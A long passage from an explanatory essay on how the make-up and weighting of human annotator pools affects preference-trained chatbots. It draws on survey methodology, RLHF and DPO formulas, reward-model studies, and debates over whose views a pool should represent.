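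By April 2021, the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly answers were only as informative as fewer than ten from a simple random sample. Unlike the 72 for the Moral Machine, this figure doesn't depend on an assumed correlation, because Bradley and colleagues could work backwards from the CDC's count. They also checked that moderate errors in the count would not change their overall conclusion.

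The Census Bureau's survey is the more instructive failure because it weighted on characteristics that mattered. In one wave, only 14 percent of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of adults. Adults with less education were less likely to have been vaccinated, so raising their share to 39 percent moved the estimate in the right direction. The survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that it may also have reached too few rural people and an unrepresentative mix of political views. It could not weight on political views because US census agencies are not allowed to ask about them.

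Weighting one Axios–Ipsos wave only by age and gender increased its error by 1 percentage point, to an overestimate of 2 points. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the difference between the surveys must therefore have come from something other than the choice of weights, most likely recruitment. Ipsos recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it gives tablets and internet access to members who have none at home. Differences in question wording may also have contributed.

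A small sample does not guarantee accuracy, though. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure.

A developer could run a similar check on its annotators by asking them a few questions for which the population's answers are already known, such as how often they use a chatbot or attend religious services. If the weighted answers are far from the known figures, the pool is unrepresentative in a way the weights haven't fixed. A good match would be reassuring but wouldn't prove the pool is representative on questions about what a chatbot should say.

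### A pool of a few dozen

Hired annotator pools are often too small to weight at all. The 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT could have filled at most 40 of the Moral Machine team's 300 cells. Even if OpenAI had sorted them only by gender and the same six age bands, each cell would have averaged about three people.

Suppose a fifth of the population is 65 or older, but only one of 40 annotators is. That person makes up 2.5 percent of the pool and needs a weight of 20 ÷ 2.5 = 8, while everyone else gets a weight of 0.82. The effective size of the pool falls from 40 to about 18. More seriously, one person represents everyone 65 or older, and if that person changes a single answer from no to yes, the result moves by 20 percentage points. A developer can cap the largest weights to limit this, but then older people are under-represented again.

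If none of the 40 annotators is over 65, weighting cannot represent that group because there are no answers to weight. The developer can drop the group, as the Moral Machine team dropped its 20 empty cells, and accept that the result describes only people 65 or younger. Or the developer can merge it with the next younger group, so that people in their fifties stand in for people in their eighties. Merging may be harmless for a question about tone but quite wrong for one about how a chatbot should discuss dementia. Recruiting ten older annotators would be better than either option.

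### Weighting preference data

When a few people make most of the comparisons, as about 20 workers did in Anthropic's early data, a developer can give everyone an equal say by dividing the weight of each comparison by the total number its rater made. This requires no census figures, only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

Correcting for demographics requires much more information. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes repeating some annotations in the training data so that the mix of annotators matches the target population. The method needs reliable population figures and accurate details about each annotator, and it reduces bias only if those details are related to the answers. The researchers tested it on two types of simulated annotators, who behaved much more predictably than real people.

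HUMAINE, the chatbot ranking based on Prolific participants, uses age, ethnic and political groups that form 96 possible combinations across the UK and the US. To avoid estimating thin cells separately, Petrova and colleagues estimated how each of the 22 groups shifts a chatbot's score, and added the shifts together. The estimate for an older Asian Democrat, for example, draws partly on data from older people of every ethnicity and partly on data from Asian people of every age. When a group has little data, the method also pulls its estimate towards the overall average. The team then weighted the shifts by each group's share of the population.

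This uses the data efficiently and can fill an empty combination with a reasonable guess. But simply adding the shifts can't capture a combination that differs from the sum of its parts. In the chatbot safety study, for example, East Asian women differed from white men although neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. Petrova and colleagues also left out gender and education, so their weights can't correct for either.

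Weighting by population share can make a result worse if the estimates for the largest groups are poor. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the opinions of demographic groups and combined the groups in several ways. Giving all groups equal weight worked best overall, partly because the simulations were less accurate for the groups that would otherwise have had the most weight. This may not apply to real respondents, because estimates based on their answers usually become more reliable as a group gets larger.

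*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) is the most direct test of weighting in training. The researchers used comparisons from 1,394 PRISM participants and tried to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They used an algorithm designed for choosing citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people selected by lottery to consider a public question. The algorithm finds panels that meet quotas for every characteristic, then sets the odds of a lottery between them so that even the people least likely to be picked have as good a chance as possible. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people.

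Sana and colleagues then trained versions of a small Llama model, one on data from a single panel drawn in the lottery and another on data from everyone, with each person weighted by their chance of being on a panel. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions according to the principles that about 1,000 Americans had written for Collective Constitutional AI.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | How often it beat unweighted training |
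|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| One matched panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

Weighting barely helped, while training on only a panel drawn by lottery, about a tenth of the data, helped a good deal. Sana and colleagues conclude that developers should make the pool representative when they collect preferences instead of correcting it afterwards. That may well be good advice, but the experiment only weakly supports it, because they drew the panel from data that had already been collected, which is also a correction afterwards. They also prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective across all the panels the lottery could have produced, so the panel's advantage over weighting can't come simply from better average representation.

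Part of the improvement may come from chance or from training on a smaller dataset. Every version had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full data. The panel still did better when the researchers shortened its training. But none of the five models in their main comparison learned from 145 people picked at random without quotas, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from matching the population.

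The panel also fell short of its target on country, which the quotas didn't cover. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. A Catholic graduate in Manchester could fill a place meant for one in Ohio, even though answers to the Moral Machine varied more by country than by any personal trait its survey recorded.

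## Whether the make-up of the pool carries through into the trained model

A chatbot learns from its annotators' choices and from a great deal of other material. In theory, training should exaggerate the majority view in the pool, so a modest change in who answers could reverse the model's answers. Researchers who have changed the pool and retrained a model have found real but mostly small effects.

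### One pair of replies

Suppose a pool contains two groups of annotators, and both groups compare the same two replies, A and B, to the same prompt. The pool's overall preference for A, written P, is each group's preference multiplied by its share of the pool:

P = group 1's share × group 1's preference for A + group 2's share × group 2's preference for A

The developer then fits a reward model. The standard method assumes that the probability of someone choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. Setting this equal to P and solving gives:

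gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

An even split gives a gap of 0, and a majority for A gives a positive gap.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If q is the probability that the model writes A rather than B, and q₀ is the probability it started with, training tries to maximise:

q × gap − beta × [q × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

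The part in square brackets measures the drift, and beta sets how much it costs. At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference to the total, which happens when:

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × exp(gap / beta)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(gap / beta). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result for RLHF and for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model.

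Suppose group 1 prefers reply A 80 percent of the time and group 2 prefers it 30 percent of the time. The model starts out equally likely to write either reply, and beta is 0.1.

| Group 1's share of the pool | Pool's preference for A (P) | Training multiplies the odds of A by | Model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.65 | 488 | 99.8% of the time |
| 50% | 0.55 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 12% |

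The winner changes when group 1 falls below 40 percent of the pool, because at 40 percent, support for A is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 percent. A small change in recruitment has a large effect on the model near that point, but even a large change has little effect far from it. For example, a pool with nobody from group 2 would raise the model's use of A only from 99.8 percent to 99.9999 percent.

The table uses a value of beta that amplifies the majority fairly mildly. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, with a 55 percent majority for A, the model would write B about once in 500 million replies.

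A perfectly representative pool would not prevent this. If 45 percent of a population preferred B, a model trained on a pool that matched the population would still write B only 12 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that a developer can encourage variety separately from closeness to the starting model. At one setting, the model's answers would divide in the same proportions as the pool, if the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. In their experiments, quality began to fall as they approached that setting, and a compromise worked best. They also point out that exaggerating the majority can be useful when the disagreement comes only from error, as when some annotators misread a company's rule.

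The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly, and training that runs until no further improvement is possible. Real reward models learn from many thousands of prompts at once, so people's choices on one subject affect the scores on another. Developers also stop training early and add other kinds of training.

The result also depends on how often the model wrote each reply before training. If it initially wrote A only 5 percent of the time, the last column of the table would read 96, 28 and 0.7 percent. With an evenly mixed pool, most of the annotators' choices would favour A, but the model would still usually write B. If a model had no chance of writing a reply at the start, no majority can teach it to write that reply. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the loss of minority views through a lopsided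 starting model "preference collapse", and reports finding it in experiments with two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

### What pooling hides

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons cannot distinguish a 65–35 split within one group from a 65–35 split between two groups that each agree internally. It also gets no information about how much the answer mattered to anyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, including who they are.

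Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that 80 of every 100 customers lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and the other 20 gain 20 points:

average benefit of mentioning the grant = 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points

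Mentioning the grant is better on average, but the comparisons show only that 80 percent of people preferred the other reply. A pool that mirrored the customers exactly would produce the same bad result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Ratings of how strongly people prefer a reply, like those in PRISM, contain some of the missing information.

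Comparisons work well when disagreement is just noise that affects every reply in the same way. In that case, the reward model normally ranks replies by their average benefit.

With more than two replies, the outcome also depends on which replies the developer includes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and every pair equally likely to come up, a reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. If 60 annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, the model ranks B first, because B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. If the developer leaves out C, the model ranks A first, because 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

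| Reply | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B. Without C, A would win, since it would need only a majority of the pool. With C included, A needs more than two-thirds, so a developer can't work out how much a skewed pool matters without also knowing what people were choosing between.

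The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win. An ordinary annotator cannot know when this would work, but an organised group might.

The Moral Machine voting system pools people differently. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each visitor and averaged them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this does to a minority. They assumed two groups whose members all think alike, and pictured each group's weights as an arrow. The averaged arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's, and the minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

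minority's share = angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the two groups

If the minority is 30 percent of voters and the arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas. The average arrow then lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 26 percent of the disputes (23.2 ÷ 90). If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the groups disagree on five dilemmas in six and the minority wins only 13 percent of the disputes. The more the groups disagree, the further the minority's share of wins falls below its 30 percent share of voters.

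Strategic voting makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate its views so that the average matches what it really wants. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since no car was going to act on their answers, but voters in a real system would have reason to.

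One alternative is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's weights. The minority would then win its fair share of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance.

### Comparing finished models with opinion polls

Much of the evidence on whose views models express comes from asking them survey questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, all now old, on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, and scored how closely they matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

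| Group | davinci (no human feedback) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people than its base models were. But the tuned model text-davinci-003 was a worse match than the base model davinci for rich, poor, liberal and conservative Americans. The match worsened more for poor and conservative Americans than for rich and liberal ones.

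Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 percent probability to a single answer. When asked whether Joe Biden was doing a good job as president, for example, it almost always gave the same answer, whereas real Democrats were divided. The formula predicts this kind of exaggeration, although other parts of the training could also have caused it.

The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the contractors who had worked on InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the contractors' opinions had passed into the models, because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models or said who produced it. Moreover, AI21 Labs' tuned model showed no shift toward these groups.

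In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after chatbot training, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before this training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans'. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Llama 2's answers were also closer to Americans' than to Jordanians', by 0.3 points before training and 4.5 points after. The other three chatbots shifted in similar ways, but the models' relative closeness to Germans and Australians barely changed.

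Human annotators can't be the whole explanation. Of the four chatbots, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons in its preference training. The other three learned from GPT-4's judgments instead. GPT-4 had learned from human feedback, so some annotators' views may have reached these three models indirectly.

Reward models should be closer to the annotators than the finished chatbot is. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) put similar survey questions to seven open reward models. The order of groups, from best matched to worst, was much the same across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, rising to 0.91 for income groups. The models best matched people in the American South with less formal education, which is almost the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's chatbots.

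The two results could both be right, because one is for a reward model and the other is for a chatbot. The measure may also favour some groups. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers will look most like whichever group is most divided, even if it has learned nothing from that group. Elle didn't vary who had supplied the preference data, so the results can't show that annotators caused the pattern.

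*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026) reports a more controlled test of a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The researchers changed only the race or gender in a prompt and had the model score the same reply each time. It gave systematically higher scores when the prompt was about a white or male person.

Even so, this bias may do little in training. Many methods compare several replies to the same prompt, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. The researchers are more concerned that the reward model gives higher scores to replies tailored to the prompt, which can train a chatbot to answer people differently according to their race or gender.

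Ryan and colleagues found a clear case of a bias that did not carry over. They used the reward model behind the chatbot Starling to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For countries that also appeared in a 2023 Gallup poll, the reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with Americans' ranking. But the chatbot trained against this reward model did not adopt its ranking and instead ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions hadn't come up in the preference training, so the reward model could not influence the answers.

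### Changing the people and training again

To find out whether the pool makes a difference, researchers have to train models on different people's answers while keeping everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each rated five replies to prompts about gender, on five qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety filters, so many were offensive.

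The researchers then made equal-sized training sets from the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used DPO to train seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each set. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The table also shows the effect of two technical choices the researchers tested with everyone's ratings.

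| Training data | Compared with | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' ratings | Conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness 4.9 points higher |
| White participants' ratings | Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher |
| Women's ratings | Men's ratings | Toxicity 3.5 points lower |
| Every individual rating | Majority vote on each reply | Toxicity 8.4 points lower |
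| Five-point scale | Yes-or-no scale | Toxicity 4.4 points lower |

The make-up of the pool carried through, with consistent effects across the seven models. The effects were also specific, in that training on women's toxicity ratings made the models less toxic but had no significant effect on their emotional awareness.

The directions make sense given how the groups rated the original replies. Men found the replies less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. Feedback from a group that sees less wrong with the replies probably corrects the model less. This doesn't mean white liberals' feedback produces better models. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to theirs, though its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

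All the group effects were small, even though each comparison replaced one group completely with another. An ordinary skew, such as 60 percent men instead of 50, would presumably have a smaller effect. The prompts also concerned gender and the replies were often offensive, so one would expect the groups to differ.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the formula, which allows a modest change in the pool to reverse the model's choice between two replies when the pool is nearly tied. Most pairs aren't nearly tied, and people within each group disagreed a good deal, with their toxicity ratings scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Ali and colleagues also measured only averages over many prompts, which could hide individual reversals in both directions.

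How the researchers handled disagreement made more difference than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untrained model. Majority voting reduced it by 15.8, and using only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9. Part of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from more data, because there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings for 1,761 replies. Even so, a company could recruit a varied group of annotators and then lose much of the variation in their ratings by taking a majority vote.

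The study does not fully isolate the effect of the pool's make-up, because participants rated replies drawn at random, so the women's and men's training sets contained different mixtures of replies. This shouldn't systematically favour either group, but it adds noise.

The trial by Sana and colleagues is harder to interpret. It found that training on data from a panel of PRISM participants chosen by lottery worked better than training on data from the full pool. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so choosing different people also meant choosing different conversations. A model might do better because its training included more useful questions, regardless of who rated the answers.

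Another of their results also counts against the simple explanation that training on Americans' preferences is the key to satisfying American principles. They trained a model on the preferences of 230 Americans whom PRISM's researchers had selected to resemble the US population. The lottery panel's model beat it in 57.6 percent of comparisons, although most of the panel lived outside the United States and the test used principles written by Americans. The panel did, however, match the US population on more characteristics than those 230 Americans did, including religion and marital status.

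Sana and colleagues also repeated the trial with smaller models. The benefit of weighting the full pool towards the US population, rather than leaving it unweighted, doubled from 0.038 on their scoring scale for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.076 for one with 8 billion. Larger models may therefore pick up more of the differences between pools, but the evidence is weak because the trial covered only three sizes, all far smaller than the leading commercial models.

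Researchers can control annotators completely by simulating them. *BA-DPO* (2026) used generated labels with known biases. Standard DPO picked up the biases in every setting and with every model tested. A modified method, which estimates the annotators' biases during training and separates them from the preference itself, removed most of the effect.

This confirms that a bias can pass from labels into a model. It says little about how much a real pool's politics or religion would affect a chatbot, because real people's biases are less regular and harder to measure. Someone also has to decide which biases are faults before a method can be used to remove them. A preference for long replies may be a fault, but a religious annotator's preference for replies that take faith seriously is the sort of difference PRISM was designed to record.

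### Other sources of a model's values

A model's answers depend on its pretraining as well as its annotators. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone compares their replies, and reward models usually start out as language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this earlier learning survives reward-model training.

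In one study, ten leading open reward models scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual goals, such as "success". One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

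Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models, before any preference training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models from different base models with identical data and settings. Ali and colleagues had instead changed the people and kept the models the same. Both changes had an effect, so neither the annotators nor the text used to train the base model fully determines a model's values. One-word answers to abstract questions may overstate the base model's role, though, because annotators' comparisons of ordinary replies contain little direct evidence about whether love is greater than freedom. Christian and colleagues conclude that a developer's choice of base model is a choice about values as well as performance.

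Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually train a model on sample answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through these stages and found that the sample answers generally set a model's values and that later preference training rarely changed them much. Ryan and colleagues found a similar pattern in how well models understood American, Indian and Nigerian English. Training on sample answers improved one model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English but 15.2 for Indian English, and preference training then had much less effect.

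Popular preference datasets may have little influence on a model's values because the replies they compare express similar values, as the Community Alignment paper argued. When *Value Drifts* used a dataset whose replies deliberately differed in values, preference training did affect the model's values, and different training methods produced different results from the same data. A representative pool is therefore most likely to matter when the replies differ in ways its members might disagree about. The people or models that write the replies may deserve as much scrutiny as the annotators.

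The instructions that annotators receive can have a large effect too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's early data, in which some workers chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. They tested the reward models on replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model learned from | Preferred the unsafe reply | Agreed with people about which reply was more helpful |
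|---|---|---|
| Choices for helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Choices for harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The two sets of choices also concerned different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap of nearly 49 points. The measure isn't comparable with Ali and colleagues' scores either. But replacing one group of annotators with another seems unlikely to change a reward model's treatment of jailbreaks this much. If a developer balanced its pool carefully and then told everyone to reward helpfulness, the instructions would still determine much of the outcome.

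### Specifications, AI judges and what is left for people

When a language model makes the comparisons by applying written principles, annotators have less influence and the people who wrote the principles have more. The judging model also has its own leanings, which come from its pretraining and from the people whose feedback it learned from.

If we treat the AI judge as another group in the pool, we can use the formula for P to see how much influence this leaves human annotators. Suppose the judge makes 80 percent of the comparisons and people make the rest, and that one pool of people would prefer A 65 percent of the time and another 45 percent.

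| AI judge's preference for A | Model writes A, with the first pool | Model writes A, with the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 50% | 77% of the time | 40% of the time |

*Beta is 0.1 and the model starts out even-handed.*

The people hardly matter when the principles give the judge a clear answer, but a fifth of the comparisons is enough to change the result when the judge is undecided. Human annotators could therefore keep considerable influence over the questions the principles leave open, which probably include some of the most contested ones. None of the experiments described here varied the specification and the pool of people separately, so the size of each effect in a real chatbot is unknown.

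The laboratories' documents don't show how much of this training still depends on human comparisons in 2026. Anthropic's September system card confirms that people still make some of them but gives no numbers, and Chalkidis found that some developers don't state in their documents whether they used any.

If human comparisons now mainly affect style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, as Lambert's account suggests, the make-up of the pool probably has little effect on whether a current chatbot solves an equation correctly. It could still affect how the chatbot talks about religion or responds to someone who is grieving. To measure that effect, a laboratory could train two copies of a model on the same prompts and replies, compared by different annotators following the same instructions. The laboratory would need a record of who made each comparison, and outsiders can't run the test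 without that record.

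## Who should be counted, and whether a representative pool has authority

A laboratory with a complete record of who made each comparison would still have to decide whose comparisons it wanted. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps landlords choose between applicants for a flat. Its users are landlords, so a pool that matched its users perfectly would contain few of the rejected applicants.

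### Users, citizens, everyone affected, humanity

The company could choose any of four target populations.

| Target population | Main reason to choose it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They pay for the product and know how well it works | Omits the applicants |
| Citizens of one country | They already make laws together, and a census describes them | Omits non-citizens and users abroad |
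| Everyone affected | They bear the consequences | Nobody has a list of them |
| Humanity | People almost everywhere use the same few models | Hard to sample and deeply divided |

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes a system's "shareholders", who help to make, sell, regulate or use it, from its "stakeholders", the wider group it affects. End users are shareholders under this definition, so a company that consults only its users hasn't consulted the wider group.

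Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, start from everyone affected, as Conitzer and colleagues do. This fits the landlord case best, but some people are affected much more than others. An applicant who loses a flat has more at stake than a neighbour who would have preferred a quieter tenant. Some of those affected, such as small children and animals, can't answer, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people may have to represent them.

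Choosing humanity raises a different problem if the aim is to find values that everyone shares. Suppose each person independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting some principle. The chance that a whole group accepts it falls quickly with the size of the group:

10 people: 0.99^10 = 90 percent

100 people: 0.99^100 = 37 percent

1,000 people: 0.99^1,000 = 0.004 percent

*Relative Principals* concludes that nobody can align a system with "the values of humanity" at any meaningful level of detail. That is a good reason to distrust a company that says its model has human values. Researchers can still treat humanity as a target population, because they can report that 60 percent of people worldwide favour something without claiming that the rest agree.

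### Adding countries together

When a population spans several countries, we also have to decide how much weight each country gets. Awad and colleagues considered weighting countries equally, by population, or by number of visitors. An example with two invented countries shows how much this choice can change the result.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 100 million |
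| Visitors to the site | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Visitors who answer yes | 70% | 40% |

by visitors = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 percent

equally = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent

by population = (10 ÷ 110) × 70 + (100 ÷ 110) × 40 = 43 percent

The same answers produce a majority for yes under two of the rules and a majority for no under the third.

Counting by visitors has the weakest justification. Country A gets four-fifths of the influence because the site happened to be popular there, which makes sense only if the visitors are the target population. Equal weighting gives every country the same influence, as the United Nations General Assembly does. This protects small countries, but each citizen of A counts ten times as much as each citizen of B. Weighting by population treats people equally but lets a few large countries decide. One compromise is to give small countries more seats per person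 than large ones, as the European Parliament does.

Both corrections also give more weight to small samples. In the Moral Machine data, weighting countries equally would give each person in the smallest published national sample (101 people) about 4,400 times the influence of each person in the largest.

If a company gave each country its own version of a chatbot to avoid the choice, the same question would come up inside each country about its regions, languages and religions.

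### Outvoted on their own risks

Counting every person equally can fail the people with the most to lose. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5 percent of a population, and a website's operators want to know whether a comment about that minority is abusive. Among the minority's members, 80 percent say yes, compared with 40 percent of everyone else.

share saying yes = 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 40 = 42 percent

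A perfectly proportional pool would clear the comment. A small pool might not include the minority at all, since 54 percent of randomly chosen groups of 12 would contain none of its members.

Coyne supports his case for diverse pools with standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position can give them knowledge that others lack. If outsiders often can't foresee how something will harm a minority, the minority's answers are better evidence of harm than the majority's. This argument is strongest on the factual question of harm. Whether the website should delete the comment is partly a question of free speech, in which the other 95 percent have a legitimate interest too.

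Other questions need expertise. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, which people often cite in favour of large crowds. If voters judge independently, adding more of them makes the majority more reliable when each is right more often than not, but less reliable when each is wrong more often than not.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
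|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

If most people misunderstand how two medicines interact, a larger representative pool will give the wrong answer more reliably. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts can also benefit from Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, and people dispute whether moral questions have one.

### Choosing a jury

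Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets a developer decide how much each group counts. They tested it on judging whether online comments are toxic.

1. The developer allocates the seats on a jury by characteristics such as race, gender and politics.
2. A model learns from an existing dataset how each annotator rates comments. It can then predict that person's rating of a new comment, much as a film website predicts what a customer will like.
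3. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It does this 100 times.
4. The median of the 100 averages becomes the verdict.

Because the model predicts individuals, the rating for a seat reserved for a Black woman can change depending on which Black woman the system draws. The developer sees this variation, which a single "Black women's view" would hide.

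Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities to test how people would use the system, and analysed the 12-person juries that 16 of them designed. In the original dataset, on average, 74 percent of a comment's annotators were white. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their original share, or about nine of the 12 seats, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. Most said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

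The moderators' juries reversed about 14 percent of a standard classifier's verdicts, especially on comments that had divided the annotators. This figure may overstate the effect of changing who was on the jury, because Gordon and colleagues' model predicted ratings better than the standard classifier even when the mix of annotators stayed the same.

The moderators deliberately oversampled these groups. Survey researchers usually weight the extra respondents back down, but the moderators didn't, which gave these groups more influence over the verdict.

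Someone has to decide how much extra influence is right, and that choice can decide the outcome. In the example of the religious minority, the expected yes vote is 47 percent with two members of the minority on the jury and 53 percent with four. The moderators who made such decisions in the study were not representative of the public either. All 18 were under 35, and 12 were white.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or seat racist jurors. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that outsiders can object, just as American lawyers can object when the other side removes jurors for unlawful reasons. They also warn that a company might use a jury to avoid taking a position and escape blame for the result.

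Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public should set the weights, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to choose the council, but it could fix the weights before anyone knew which comments they would affect, whereas a developer adjusting a jury can see how each change affects the verdict. Equal weights are also a choice, though they are probably easier to justify to people who lose the vote.

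### The argument for authority

The weight given to each group matters most when its answers help decide something. Coyne argues in three steps that annotators can have this kind of authority.

1. A random or representative group can speak for the population it comes from.
2. A developer can consent to be bound by the group's decisions.
3. Those decisions then give the developer a reason to act, even if the developer thinks they are wrong.

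Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any authority. He finds it more plausible that a group chosen by lot could have some, and notes that several philosophers want to choose legislators this way.

A close vote illustrates the difference between authority and evidence. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen adults vote on whether a chatbot should give its own opinion about politics, and 52 percent say yes. If the vote is only evidence of public opinion, it shows that the public is divided. With a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, it doesn't establish which side is larger, so a developer could reasonably keep its own view. If the group has authority, the 52 percent settles the question, as a majority of one can in a parliament.

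Coyne doesn't want to settle every question this way. He would generally leave matters of style to companies, because they own their products and have an interest in how those products speak. He thinks authority fits best where reasonable people persistently disagree and the decision affects the public.

#### Can the group speak for the population?

A lottery treats people equally because anyone might be chosen. This argument doesn't apply to a quota sample from an online panel, however well the sample matches the census, because people who never joined the panel had no chance of selection.

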